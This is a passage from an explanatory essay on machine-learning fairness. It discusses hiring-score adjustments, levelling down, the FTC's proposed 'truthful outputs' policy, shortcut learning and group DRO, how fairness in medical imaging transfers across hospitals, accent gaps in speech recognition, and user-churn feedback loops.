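Here x is all the applicant information given to the model, E(Y | x) is the applicant's expected performance, and Pr(G = 1 | x) is the probability that an applicant with those features belongs to the minority group. λ is 0 if the employer sets no limit on disparity, and it rises as the limit gets stricter. The formula uses a probability because American law generally prohibits employers from using an applicant's race in the score. The training data includes race, but when the algorithm scores applicants, it has to estimate race from their other features.

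Suppose 100 white and 100 Black applicants compete for 50 jobs, and their test results fall into three profiles.

| Profile | Expected output | White applicants | Black applicants | Share Black | Adjusted score (λ = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 40 | 10 | 20% | 84 |
| 2 | 74 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 84 |
| 3 | 60 | 35 | 65 | 65% | 73 |

Within each profile, Black and white applicants are equally productive, so expected output is an unbiased score. After the adjustment, profiles 1 and 2 both score 84. White applicants with that score will average 77.7 in output because most come from profile 1, while Black applicants with the same score will average 75.7 because most come from profile 2. The adjustment has therefore created differential prediction, which the original score did not have.

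Without adjustment, the employer hires everyone in profile 1, which is 40% of white applicants and 10% of Black applicants. To equalise the hiring rates, it has to raise λ slightly above 20 and hire everyone in profile 2. Expected output per hire drops from 80 to 74. The ten Black applicants in profile 1, who were among the strongest candidates, lose their places because their test results resemble those of white applicants.

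Much of this loss comes from guessing applicants' race. An employer that could use race openly would take the best 25 people from each group. Its hires would average 78.2, and all ten of those Black applicants would keep their places.

Zhang and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated applicants with five predictors, including biodata, cognitive ability and a structured interview. In 90% of 4,320 runs, adding race produced a statistically significant improvement in the prediction of performance. A single regression line for all applicants usually overestimated Black applicants' performance. On average, race and its interaction with the score explained a modest extra 2.6% of the variation in performance. In one set of simulations, raising the required ratio of selection rates from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced validity from 0.48 to 0.37. At a ratio of 0.7 or more, the adjusted model rejected over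 20% of the minority applicants whom an unadjusted model would have selected. The relationship between scores and performance also differed between groups in entry-level test data from a Fortune 500 company, although the groups there performed almost equally well.

The proof assumes that the unadjusted model already predicts Y as well as possible and that Y is the outcome the employer cares about. If Y is instead a supervisor's rating that puts Black staff two points too low, the Black applicants who scored 84 will actually average 77.7, the same as the white applicants, and the adjustment will have removed a bias.

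The theorem also doesn't establish how much validity an employer must give up. In a second study in the same article, Hickman and colleagues added copies of high-performing minority employees' records to the training data until the groups no longer differed. The resulting model had slightly smaller group differences and was slightly less accurate.

HireVue, which sells video interviews scored by software, reports a better result. In *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data* (2023), Rottman, Gardner and colleagues tested two methods on recorded interviews. The first deletes predictors that both widen group differences and weaken validity. The second adds a penalty for group differences to the quantity the model minimises in training, and developers can increase the penalty and measure how validity changes. Both methods reduced group differences while maintaining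 validity, and the penalty worked better.

The authors all worked for HireVue, which profits if customers believe this, so a test by outsiders would be stronger evidence. But the result is plausible. A recorded interview yields very many overlapping predictors, so a developer can often replace one with another that carries nearly the same information and has a smaller group difference. The result is also compatible with the theorem, since a model can keep almost all of its validity and still show some differential prediction.

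### Levelling down

In the hiring example, some applicants lost their places because others gained them. A fairness method can also make one group worse off without helping anybody. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this levelling down in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, and illustrate it with an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer. Suppose the system identifies 90% of future cases among white patients but only 70% among Black patients. The developers lower the threshold for Black patients, which raises the share of cases found in that group to 80% but causes more false alarms. Lowering it further would cause more false alarms than the hospital can accept.

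A gap of ten percentage points remains. The developers can close it by relabelling some white patients from high risk to low risk, until the system finds only 80% of cases in that group too. The system then misses another 100 of every 1,000 white patients who will develop cancer, and no Black patient benefits.

Developers rarely set out to do this. A rule that two groups' rates must be equal doesn't specify what the rate should be, and developers usually pick the model that satisfies the rule with the least loss of accuracy. Changing low-confidence predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have some. Changing them in both groups brings the rates together somewhere between the original two. Raising the worse-off group all the way to the other group's level would mean changing higher-confidence predictions, which would reduce accuracy more.

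The lender from the first section faces this problem if it tries to equalise both of its error rates. Unless it lends to everyone, it has to refuse about 12 of the 50 high scorers in group A, around ten of whom would have repaid, and approve about six low scorers in group B, of whom only one or so would repay. The lender loses money on both changes.

Mittelstadt and colleagues found the same pattern in two popular free toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, when they ran the toolkits' own example code on income and credit data. Each time, the method raised the rate for the disadvantaged group and lowered it for the advantaged one. They also cite a study of image recognition by Zietlow and colleagues (2022), in which most fairness methods reduced the average share of true cases found in every group. The image models could fit their training data perfectly, so error rates measured on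 that data were uninformative, and none of the published methods had used separate data to check. Their apparent gains in fairness probably came from the models getting worse.

Levelling down is therefore most likely when a developer makes equality the target, sets no minimum level of performance, and chooses the most accurate model that meets the target. It is hard to see in the usual reports because they give only the gap between groups. In the cancer example, levelling down would look like complete success in such a report because the gap shrinks from 20 points to zero.

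To detect it, an auditor needs each group's rate before and after the change, measured on people who were not in the training data. The auditor can then restore the original predictions for the group that lost out and see whether the other group is any worse off. If the number of jobs or hospital places is fixed, the other group usually will be worse off, which means the change had helped it. In the cancer example, restoring the predictions would not hurt the other group. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing the equality rule with a minimum, such as finding at least 80% of cancers in every group, which would not require lowering the 90% rate for white patients.

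### "Truthful outputs" and the FTC

The American government has gone further, claiming that correcting for group differences makes an AI system untruthful. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The order cited Colorado's AI law as an example and warned that such a law could "force AI models to produce false results".

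The FTC (2026) responded in July with a proposed policy statement, which its commissioners voted 2–0 to release for comment. According to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC reasons that AI companies have told customers, directly or by implication, that their systems try to do what users ask as accurately as the technology allows, and that customers reasonably believe this. Under this theory, a company that secretly steers its system towards another goal misleads its customers, and Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices. One of the FTC's examples is a company that trains a model to distort answers to factual questions to correct "historical injustices". Ordinary hallucinations, where a model makes things up because of technical limits, do not count as deception.

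A company can avoid liability by disclosing its aims, but only if the disclosure is prominent and persistent enough to change what people expect. A line in the terms of service may not be enough. According to *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, an analysis by another law firm, Steptoe, companies could therefore obey both the FTC and the states by telling users that a system puts compliance with state law ahead of the accuracy they expect.

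The FTC concedes that the FTC Act does not expressly override state law, but argues that it does so implicitly wherever the two conflict. It argues that a state law requiring a company to deceive its customers would conflict with Section 5. It also says that a company cannot excuse a hidden distortion by pointing to a state law that encouraged it.

Civil liberties and consumer groups asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) argues that complying with laws against discrimination isn't deceptive, because reasonable customers expect companies to obey the law. EPIC adds that discrimination by an algorithm may violate Section 5 as an unfair practice, because it causes substantial harm that people cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. The FTC took a similar view of the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, finding that its facial recognition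 system had particularly harmed Black, Asian, Latino and women customers.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) distinguishes speech from conduct. A developer's choices about what a chatbot will say resemble an editor's choices, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects them from the government. Rejecting a job applicant is conduct, which states have regulated for decades. On this view, a law against discriminatory hiring software doesn't force anyone to say anything false.

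Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) dispute the idea that an AI system has a truthful output that a state could alter. Every stage of development involves human judgment. Developers choose the training data, and then choose which answers to reward when they turn a raw language model into a useful product. The groups accept that accuracy has a clear meaning for a system that diagnoses disease, where doctors can check the answer, but find its meaning much less clear for one that evaluates job applications. They also note that the FTC offered no survey of what customers expect.

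The argument about overriding state law looks weakest. An agency uses a policy statement to explain to the public how it reads the law, and the statement creates no new duties. The same three groups point to a 2010 case in which a federal appeals court threw out an order against the cable company Comcast because the agency that issued it had tried to enforce principles from a policy statement without authority from Congress. The International Center for Law & Economics thinks the FTC could usefully clarify that obeying state law is no defence to a charge of deception, but even it told the FTC that implied override fits the FTC Act poorly.

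The Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal on 31 August 2026, a month after comments closed.

### When a changed output is false

The FTC is right about some cases. If a user asks who signed a treaty and the developer has trained the model to name someone who didn't, the answer is false whatever the motive. Google's Gemini made a similar error in 2024 when it drew German soldiers of the Second World War as people of several races. A risk score can also be false, as in the cancer example, where the developers relabel white patients as low risk even though the system estimated their risk to be higher.

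Scores adjusted by the formula in Zhang and colleagues' theorem are a less obvious case. An applicant in profile 2 gets a score of 84 but has an expected output of 74. A vendor that tells employers the score is a forecast of output is giving them a number it knows is ten points too high, but it can truthfully describe the score as a ranking that balances output against diversity. Disclosure does settle this case, as the FTC suggests. But ordinary deception law already covers vendors that misdescribe their products, and the FTC has used it against companies that exaggerated the accuracy of their AI tools.

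Other corrections don't change the model's predictions. A lender that lowers its approval threshold from 0.75 to 0.70 approves more people, but each applicant's estimated chance of repayment stays the same. The new threshold is a decision about whom to approve, so it can be unprofitable or unwise, but it can't be false.

A developer can also change what the model predicts, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they replaced cost with illness. Both models gave undistorted forecasts of their targets, and the error was in using the cost forecast to find sick patients. A rule that protected the original output as "truthful" would have kept that error in place.

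The ACLU gives a similar example from LinkedIn, whose recommendation algorithm promoted men over women because men searched for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. The ACLU treats this as an inaccurate output that civil rights law would help to correct. Whether correcting it would improve accuracy depends on what recruiters want. If they want the most qualified people, the ACLU is right. If they want the people most likely to reply to a message, the algorithm may have been accurate, and favouring women would make it less so.

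## Whether a model that fails some groups fails in new settings

Claim 2 is that the defect behind a disparity will make a model perform worse on new people. Firms usually estimate performance on new people from a test set, a sample of records kept out of training, and quote the average over the whole sample. That average can be good even when one group gets poor results. The cause of those poor results determines whether they matter to anyone outside the group.

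### How an average hides a weak group

Suppose a model makes errors for 5% of users in group A and 25% of users in group B. If 90% of a firm's users are in group A, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25%, or 7%. If the firm then uses the same model in a market where the two groups are the same size, the overall error rate is 15%.

With any number of groups,

overall error = s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ + … + sₖeₖ

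where s is a group's share of users and e is its error rate. With two groups, the overall error changes by the change in the weaker group's share times the gap between the groups, which here is 0.4 × 20 points, or 8 points. A model with no gap would have the same error in any mix of these groups, so this part of claim 2 is simple arithmetic.

The arithmetic doesn't show that closing the gap is worthwhile. A model with a 15% error rate in both groups has the same overall error rate whatever the mix of groups, but it makes more than twice as many errors as the original model in the firm's home market and no fewer in the new one.

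The formula also assumes that each group's error rate stays the same in the new setting. The rate can change even if the model's input data look the same. Suppose a screening model misses 20% of sick people and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Its error rate is 6.5% in a group where 10% are sick and 11% in a group where 40% are sick. If the disease becomes more common in one group, that group's error rate will rise even though the model is as good at recognising the disease as before.

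Finally, the firm has to know which groups to compare. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) describes a method for firms that don't. It estimates the model's average performance on the worst-served subpopulation of a given size, such as 10% of users, without anyone listing the groups in advance. This covers overlapping groups, such as older Black women. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic, because a real market may never consist only of the worst-served users.

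### Learning a shortcut

A performance gap between groups can also be a sign of a fault that affects everybody. During training, a model may learn to rely on a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the right answer in most training examples but not in a minority of them. The model then does well on the majority for the wrong reason.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built an image benchmark called Waterbirds to study this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They placed photographs of birds on backgrounds of land or water and trained models to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds were on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land.

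The background alone gives the right answer for about 95% of the training images, so a model that relies on it avoids most of the penalty for errors. The 56 waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the images and add little to the average penalty. After ordinary training, the model correctly classified 97.3% of new images overall, but only 60.0% in the worst of the four groups formed by combining bird type and background. It had classified every training image correctly, so a developer who checked only the training data would have found no gap between groups.

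The same thing happens with pictures of people. Sagawa and colleagues trained models to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photos. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. Average accuracy was 94.8%, but it was 41.1% in the worst group.

A gap caused by a shortcut supports claim 2, because the model will make errors wherever the cue suggests the wrong answer. In Waterbirds, where the cue is the background, this happens with both landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. But comparing groups exposes a shortcut only if the groups differ in the cue. Comparing male birds with female birds would probably not show that the model relies on the background.

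### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimises the average penalty over all examples. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, instead minimises the average penalty of whichever group has the highest one. Sagawa and colleagues' version works like this:

1. The developer labels every training example with its group and gives each group a weight. The weights add up to 1.
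2. The algorithm draws an example and measures the model's penalty on it.
3. It multiplies the weight of that example's group by e^(η × penalty), where η is a small number chosen by the developer, and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1 again. If two groups each have a weight of 0.5, η is 0.1 and the penalty is 2, the group's weight rises to 0.55.
4. It adjusts the model to reduce the penalty on that example, taking a bigger step if the group has a bigger weight.
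5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 many times, so groups with high penalties get more and more influence until the model improves on them.

The finished model doesn't need to know anyone's group.

At first the method gave uneven results. The image models were flexible enough to fit every training example, so the penalty for errors fell almost to zero in every group, and the method could not tell which groups needed more weight. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with or without group DRO. Group DRO worked well only after the researchers prevented a perfect fit, either by stopping training early or by adding a strong penalty on large parameter values.

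| Task | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 63.7% | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 94.9% | 47.8% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI (whether one sentence contradicts another) | 82.8% | 66.4% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

*Accuracy on new examples, after tuning each method.*

A simpler method, which draws training examples equally often from every group, achieved most of the gain on the two image tasks. On the sentence task, it performed slightly worse than ordinary training for the worst group.

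For a firm, group DRO is like insurance against a change in the data. On Waterbirds, it lowers average accuracy by 3.5 points if the mix of images stays the same. If waterbirds on land are the worst group under ordinary training, and the other images keep the same proportions relative to one another, group DRO becomes more accurate than ordinary training once waterbirds on land exceed about 12% of all images. A firm that expects them to exceed that share should use group DRO, but a firm that expects them to stay near 1% would lose accuracy by using it.

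### Shortcuts in current models

Researchers have since found other ways to raise accuracy for the worst-performing group. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) reports that DFR, which retrains only a model's last layer on balanced data, reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 86.0% for group DRO. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports more than 90% even when every training image shows the bird on its matching background.

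Developers still have to use such a method to get these results. In *Mind the Tail* (2026), models trained on a random selection of the Waterbirds images had a worst-group accuracy of 52.3%. Including more of the exceptions raised it to 63.7%, so the number of examples from each group explained only part of the low accuracy.

Using a larger model does not reliably fix poor performance on some groups. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, found that larger pre-trained models consistently did better on the worst group in Waterbirds, and advised developers to use them. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models that match images to text, with less encouraging results. In their hardest test, UrbanCars, the model has to tell city cars from country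 cars when the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, may both suggest the wrong answer.

Three of their models scored between 83% and 85% on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, but had worst-group accuracies of 31%, 74% and 86% on UrbanCars. When models differed only in size, the larger ones averaged 2.6 points higher on ImageNet but 4.2 points lower in the worst group on UrbanCars. Training data mattered more than size. Models trained on a carefully filtered dataset of about two billion images averaged 78.7% in the worst group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size.

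A buyer who chose the model with the highest ImageNet score of those three would have got the one with 74% and missed the one with 86%. The other two were 0.1 points apart on ImageNet, but one was the most reliable of the three when the cues misled and the other was the least. This is a good reason to test models by group, whatever one thinks of fairness. But worst-group accuracy is not a complete test either. *Change is Hard* (2023) found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, which is the share of images assigned to a category that belong there, measured for the category where that share is lowest.

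### Unfairness as failure on somebody's examples

Some researchers go further than claim 2 and define unfairness as poor performance on new people or in new settings. In *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions*, Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) propose that anyone with an interest in a system, such as developers, journalists, activists or members of an affected group, should be able to put together a "stress test" for it. A stress test is a set of real examples with a pass mark. On this view, a system is fair only relative to a particular set of tests, and it has to pass all of them. Any claim of fairness should therefore prompt people to ask which examples were used and who collected them.

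A stress test can contain a single example. Lopez-Paz and colleagues would reject a system for giving one person a non-human label, even though one error barely changes average performance. They also want testers to be able to keep their examples private, so that companies can't train on them. Companies would have to sign their predictions digitally, so that they can't quietly replace a model after a complaint.

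They list 18 well-known complaints that fit this account, including cameras that reported open-eyed Asian people as blinking and speech recognition that worked less well for some accents. In these cases, the model misses a known right answer for an identifiable group of people. The account can also cover the care-management algorithm that used cost as a proxy for illness, if the tester has medical measurements. A test that used the hospital's bills as the right answers would miss the problem.

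The account fits complaints about unequal outcomes less well. Lopez-Paz and colleagues list four, including the finding that white residents were about twice as likely as Black residents to qualify for Amazon's free same-day delivery. They suggest comparing results on two datasets, one for each group. But the results can differ even when the model makes no errors. The lender with perfect predictions and unequal approval rates would pass every accuracy test, and so might a retailer that correctly estimates what each customer will pay.

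The stress test they suggest for COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending, consists of Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend. Defendants like these were in the original data, so they are not a new population. Nobody can identify them until the outcome is known, and a difference in base rates alone can raise their false alarm rate. Failing this test is no evidence that the tool would work badly in another county, though it may be a serious objection to the tool.

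If testers can choose examples after seeing the outcomes, they can find a failure in any imperfect model, and claim 2 becomes true by definition. But a firm needs to know whether its model will fail in the specific setting it is about to enter. Testing also has practical limits, which Lopez-Paz and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a rejected loan applicant usually can't stress-test the bank's model.

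### Chest X-rays at other hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, directly tested whether fairness achieved in one place carries over to others. They used about 854,000 chest X-rays from six public datasets, collected in Boston, Stanford, Bethesda (two datasets), Alicante and Hanoi. They trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays, one for every combination of:

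- four tasks (finding an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs or a collapsed lung, or recognising an X-ray with no disease)
- four ways of grouping patients (by age, race, sex, or race and sex together)
- six training methods, including group DRO
- 12 technical settings and three random starting points

They then tested the models on the other five datasets combined. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in how often the model missed disease.

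In Boston, ordinary models had large gaps, up to 30 percentage points between age groups. Several of the training methods closed these gaps with little loss in AUROC, the chance that a random X-ray with the disease gets a higher score than a random X-ray without it. But the fairer models often did worse on other measures, such as calibration.

The researchers then asked, for each of the 16 combinations of task and grouping, whether the models with the smallest gaps in Boston also had the smallest gaps elsewhere. The correlation was at least 0.5 in eight combinations, positive but weaker in three, and negative in five, where the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. It was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs by age and −0.50 for a collapsed lung by race and sex.

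In every combination, a model's overall accuracy in Boston predicted its overall accuracy elsewhere well, but its group gap in Boston was often a poor predictor of even its group gap elsewhere. These results give no support to the idea that a gap is an early warning of general failure. They don't rule out claim 2, because the study did not check whether knowing the gap would have improved the forecast of overall accuracy. The results on race depend on a single outside hospital, since only the Boston and Stanford datasets record race.

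Yang and colleagues break down the fairness gap in a new setting into the gap in the original setting plus the difference between the two groups' changes in error. One model trained at Stanford classified sick men and sick women as healthy at almost the same rate there, so an audit at Stanford would have passed it. In Boston, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which produced a gap of 3.2 points.

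Fairness can also fail to carry over from one period to another. *How Robust is Your Fairness?* (2022) used two methods that reduced differences in error rates on American census data from before 1996. On census data from 2015, the resulting models were almost as unfair as an uncorrected model.

### Removing information about groups

Yang and colleagues found a better way to choose a model that will be fair elsewhere than picking the one with the smallest gap between groups in Boston. An image model converts each X-ray into a list of numbers, called a representation, before it makes a prediction. The researchers measured how easily a second model could recover a patient's age, race or sex from those numbers. The models for which this was hardest had smaller gaps on outside datasets, on average, than the models that were fairest in Boston. The average covers 42 combinations of outside dataset,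 task and grouping.

However, removing as much demographic information as possible can create new bias, as Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) show in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* If a model's representations have the same overall distribution in both groups, the model must flag the same share of each group. If 50% of men and 20% of women have a disease, the two groups' error rates must then add up to at least 30 percentage points, however good the data are.

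Their experiments support this. On one Dutch dataset, altered to widen the difference in base rates, removing group information cut the gap in selection rates from 30 points to 1 but raised the gap in error rates from 5 points to 31. AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.71.

Parikh and colleagues got better results by matching the groups only among people with the same outcome, so that sick women resemble sick men and healthy women resemble healthy men. On the same dataset, this cut the gap in error rates to 3 points and left AUROC at 0.89. When they widened the difference in base rates after training, as happens when a disease becomes more common in one group, the gap in error rates stayed between 3 and 5 points. In models trained to have equal selection rates, the gap in selection rates grew from 2 points to 19.

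However, this protection depends on the sick people in each group looking the same before and after the change. Parikh and colleagues' experiments guaranteed this because they simulated the change by deleting cases. A new hospital might not meet this condition, since it may have different scanners, or doctors who label the disease differently.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. None of the methods that Parikh and colleagues tried removed group information completely, and they suspect that earlier studies found benefits because the methods removed only the excess. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, had already proved that methods for removing group information face fundamental limits when the test data come from the same source as the training data. They advise developers to identify how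 their dataset is biased before choosing a remedy.

### Gaps that come from the cutoff

Some gaps depend more on where the developer sets the cutoff than on how well the model recognises disease. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models on the same Boston and Stanford datasets, using one cutoff per model for all patients. Within each hospital, they found no statistically significant racial difference in AUROC for any model. But false alarm rates differed significantly in 107 models in Boston and 54 at Stanford. The typical difference between the highest and lowest groups was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the disease in Boston and 6 at Stanford.

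The groups with fewer false alarms also tended to have more missed cases. Among Boston patients under 40, the typical model wrongly flagged 13% of Hispanic patients' X-rays and 28% of white patients' X-rays. It missed 50% of true cases among the Hispanic patients and 30% among the white patients. The models gave Hispanic patients lower scores overall, so the shared cutoff was in effect stricter for them. The differences in false alarms appeared even when the network that processed the images had random weights, and training on racially balanced data did not remove them.

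A developer could change such a gap by moving the cutoff, though Lotfinia and colleagues did not test this. They also did not show that the models rank patients of every race equally well. In Boston, a difference in AUROC of up to about 0.08 would typically not have counted as significant. Unlike with race, more than half of the models had significant differences in AUROC between age groups.

Their study also shows that pooling data from different hospitals can mislead an auditor. When they pooled patients from both hospitals, 40 of the 117 models had a significant racial difference in AUROC. But the hospitals had different racial mixes, so some of the apparent racial difference may have been a difference between hospitals.

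### What a gap predicts

On this evidence, a performance gap between groups predicts well whether a model will fail the same group among similar people, and whether its overall error will rise if that group becomes a larger share of them. The gap only weakly predicts failure for anyone else, unless a shortcut causes it. In a very different setting, it may not even predict which group will do worse. A firm planning to use a model in a new setting should therefore find out what causes the gap.

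| Cause of the gap | What to expect in a new setting | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A shortcut | Errors in any group where the cue and the answer come apart | Compare error rates with and without the cue, within each group |
| Too few training examples from one group | Errors for that group, and a higher average if it grows | Add examples from the group, retrain and test again |
| One cutoff for groups with different scores | A larger, smaller or reversed gap, depending on local scores | Compare AUROC by group, then examine the cutoff on local data |

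None of these checks replaces a test in the new setting, and many developers don't run one. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of AI that identifies standard views in pregnancy scans. Only 27 tested the model at a centre whose data wasn't used in training, and accuracy there was typically 6.4 points lower. Only 11 compared results between groups of mothers, and five of those found significant gaps of more than five points.

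## Whether firms lose money when a product works badly for some customers

Claim 3, that the firm bears the loss, is most likely to hold when a model fails the person paying for it. Speech recognition is a good test because people use it directly and researchers have measured how well it works for different speakers.

### Speech recognition in 2020

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested speech-to-text services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 42 white and 73 Black Americans. They cut the recordings into clips of 5 to 50 seconds and matched clips from the two groups by age, gender and length. That left 2,141 clips from each group, or 19.8 hours in total.

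The researchers measured the speech recognition software's word error rate, which is the number of words the software replaces, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words the person said. If someone says "turn off the kitchen light" and the software writes "turn off the chicken light", the word error rate is one in five, or 20%.

The transcription services' average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Black men had the highest rate, at 41%. Microsoft's service made the fewest errors (27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers). Apple's made the most (45% and 23%), possibly because it transcribed speech as it arrived, while the others seemed to wait for the whole clip.

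These averages understate the difference for a customer, who may tolerate a few wrong words but can't use a transcript that is mostly wrong. The services got more than half the words wrong in 23% of Black speakers' clips and 1.6% of white speakers' clips, a ratio of 14 to 1.

The software knew at least 98% of the words that each group used, so vocabulary did not explain the gap. The gap was equally large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, which suggests that the problem was in the part of the software that interprets sounds. The software also tended to make more errors with people who used more features of African American Vernacular English. In Rochester, New York, where the Black interviewees used few of these features, their error rates were close to those of white Californians. Companies can work on this problem by training the software on more varied recordings, as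 Koenecke and colleagues recommended.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with companies' disclosures, found that none of the five companies disclosed this gap before or after the study. If they thought the gap was costing them much money, they did not say so in their disclosures.

### Newer systems

Speech recognition has improved since 2020, but large gaps between accents remain. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared a standard American or southern British accent with the accent that had the most errors. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish speakers, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*. The gap narrowed significantly over the period in only two of the eight sets.

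When a new system did worse than an older one, error rates also rose more for speakers with minority accents. On one set of short sentences, Meta's 2023 system MMS had an error rate 65 points higher than an earlier OpenAI system for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language. Developers can easily miss an increase like this because only 12 of the 61 tests they reported for these systems took any account of accents.

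A wide gap does not always mean that the worse-served group has a reason to switch. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) reports these word error rates for two widely used models:

| Model | White speakers | Black speakers | American accent | Indian accent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's whisper-large-v3 | 9.4% | 10.2% | 7.5% | 19.0% |
| Alibaba's qwen3-asr-1.7b | 2.8% | 8.5% | 5.8% | 7.8% |

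Customers compare a product with its rivals, and may never learn how well it works for other people. A Black customer would get fewer errors from the Alibaba model than from the OpenAI model, even though the OpenAI model treats Black and white speakers more equally by the usual measures. The Alibaba model makes three times as many errors for Black speakers as for white ones. An Indian customer has a much stronger reason to leave the OpenAI model, because the Alibaba model would make fewer than half as many errors for them.

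*When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) found that two spoken chatbots also answered some speakers' questions correctly more often than others'. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 was right 93.8% of the time for speakers with a general American accent and 88.1% for speakers with a Mandarin accent. Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live scored 94.6% and 89.8%. Both gave wrong answers nearly twice as often to the Mandarin-accented speakers. That is about the same ratio as between Black and white speakers in 2020, though errors were far rarer overall.

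Some newer models do better. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) found that OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni had word error rates between 5.8% and 9.1% for every accent tested. However, the voices were computer-generated, and real speech may be harder to transcribe.

These figures don't cover people whose language a product doesn't support. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) gives speakers of Wolof, Igbo and Haitian Creole as examples, and points out that a word error rate can't measure their exclusion because there is no transcript to check. They probably never signed up, so they won't appear in a company's cancellation records either.

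### How a group can disappear from the data

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled what happens if badly served users leave:

1. A company trains a model on data from its current users, minimising the average penalty for errors.
2. Some users quit. The higher a group's error rate, the more of its members leave.
3. A fixed number of new users join from each group.
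4. The company retrains the model on whoever is now using it. A group that has shrunk as a share of users has less influence on the new model, which may serve it worse.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat.

For each group, the number of users in the next round is

next users = current users × ν(R) + b

where R is the group's average penalty, ν(R) is the share of users who stay at that level, and b is the number who join.

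Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups join a service every month, and users' chance of leaving in a month equals their group's error rate. The error rate is 10% in group A and 20% in group B. Each group grows until the number leaving matches the 1,000 joining, which happens at 10,000 users in group A and 5,000 in group B.

| Stage | Error, A | Error, B | Users, A | Users, B | Average error |
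|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 10% | 20% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 15.0% |
| Numbers settle | 10% | 20% | 10,000 | 5,000 | 13.3% |
| Numbers settle after retraining | 8% | 40% | 12,500 | 2,500 | 13.3% |

Group B is now a smaller share of users, so the average error falls from 15% to 13.3% even though the product has not improved for anyone. The company then retrains on data that comes mostly from group A. If this changes the error rates to 8% for group A and 40% for group B, group B shrinks by half, but the average error and the total number of users do not change. A manager who watched only those two numbers would see nothing wrong. Yet the company would have 20,000 users if the error rate were 10% in both groups, so it is missing out on a quarter of its potential customers.

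The average can even improve while one group's service gets worse, as *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) notes.

The process can start even when a model treats groups equally. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups of the same size with a model that served both well. The best model for either group alone would have been no better than a coin toss for the other. Small random differences in accuracy made one group slightly smaller, and retraining then favoured the larger group. In most runs, the model's accuracy for the smaller group dropped rapidly after about 300 rounds.

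Equal treatment is provably unstable if improving the model for one group harms the other enough and users are sensitive enough to errors. In one example, a model has to choose a single number for everybody. Group A wants −1 and group B wants 1. If the groups are the same size, ordinary training picks the average, 0. If group A gets slightly bigger, the number moves towards −1, which makes more of group B leave and moves the number further.

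To prevent this, they used a form of robust training that, unlike group DRO, needs no group labels. It ignores examples whose penalty is below a threshold and, for the rest, squares the amount by which the penalty exceeds it. With this method, accuracy in the simulation stayed at about 80%.

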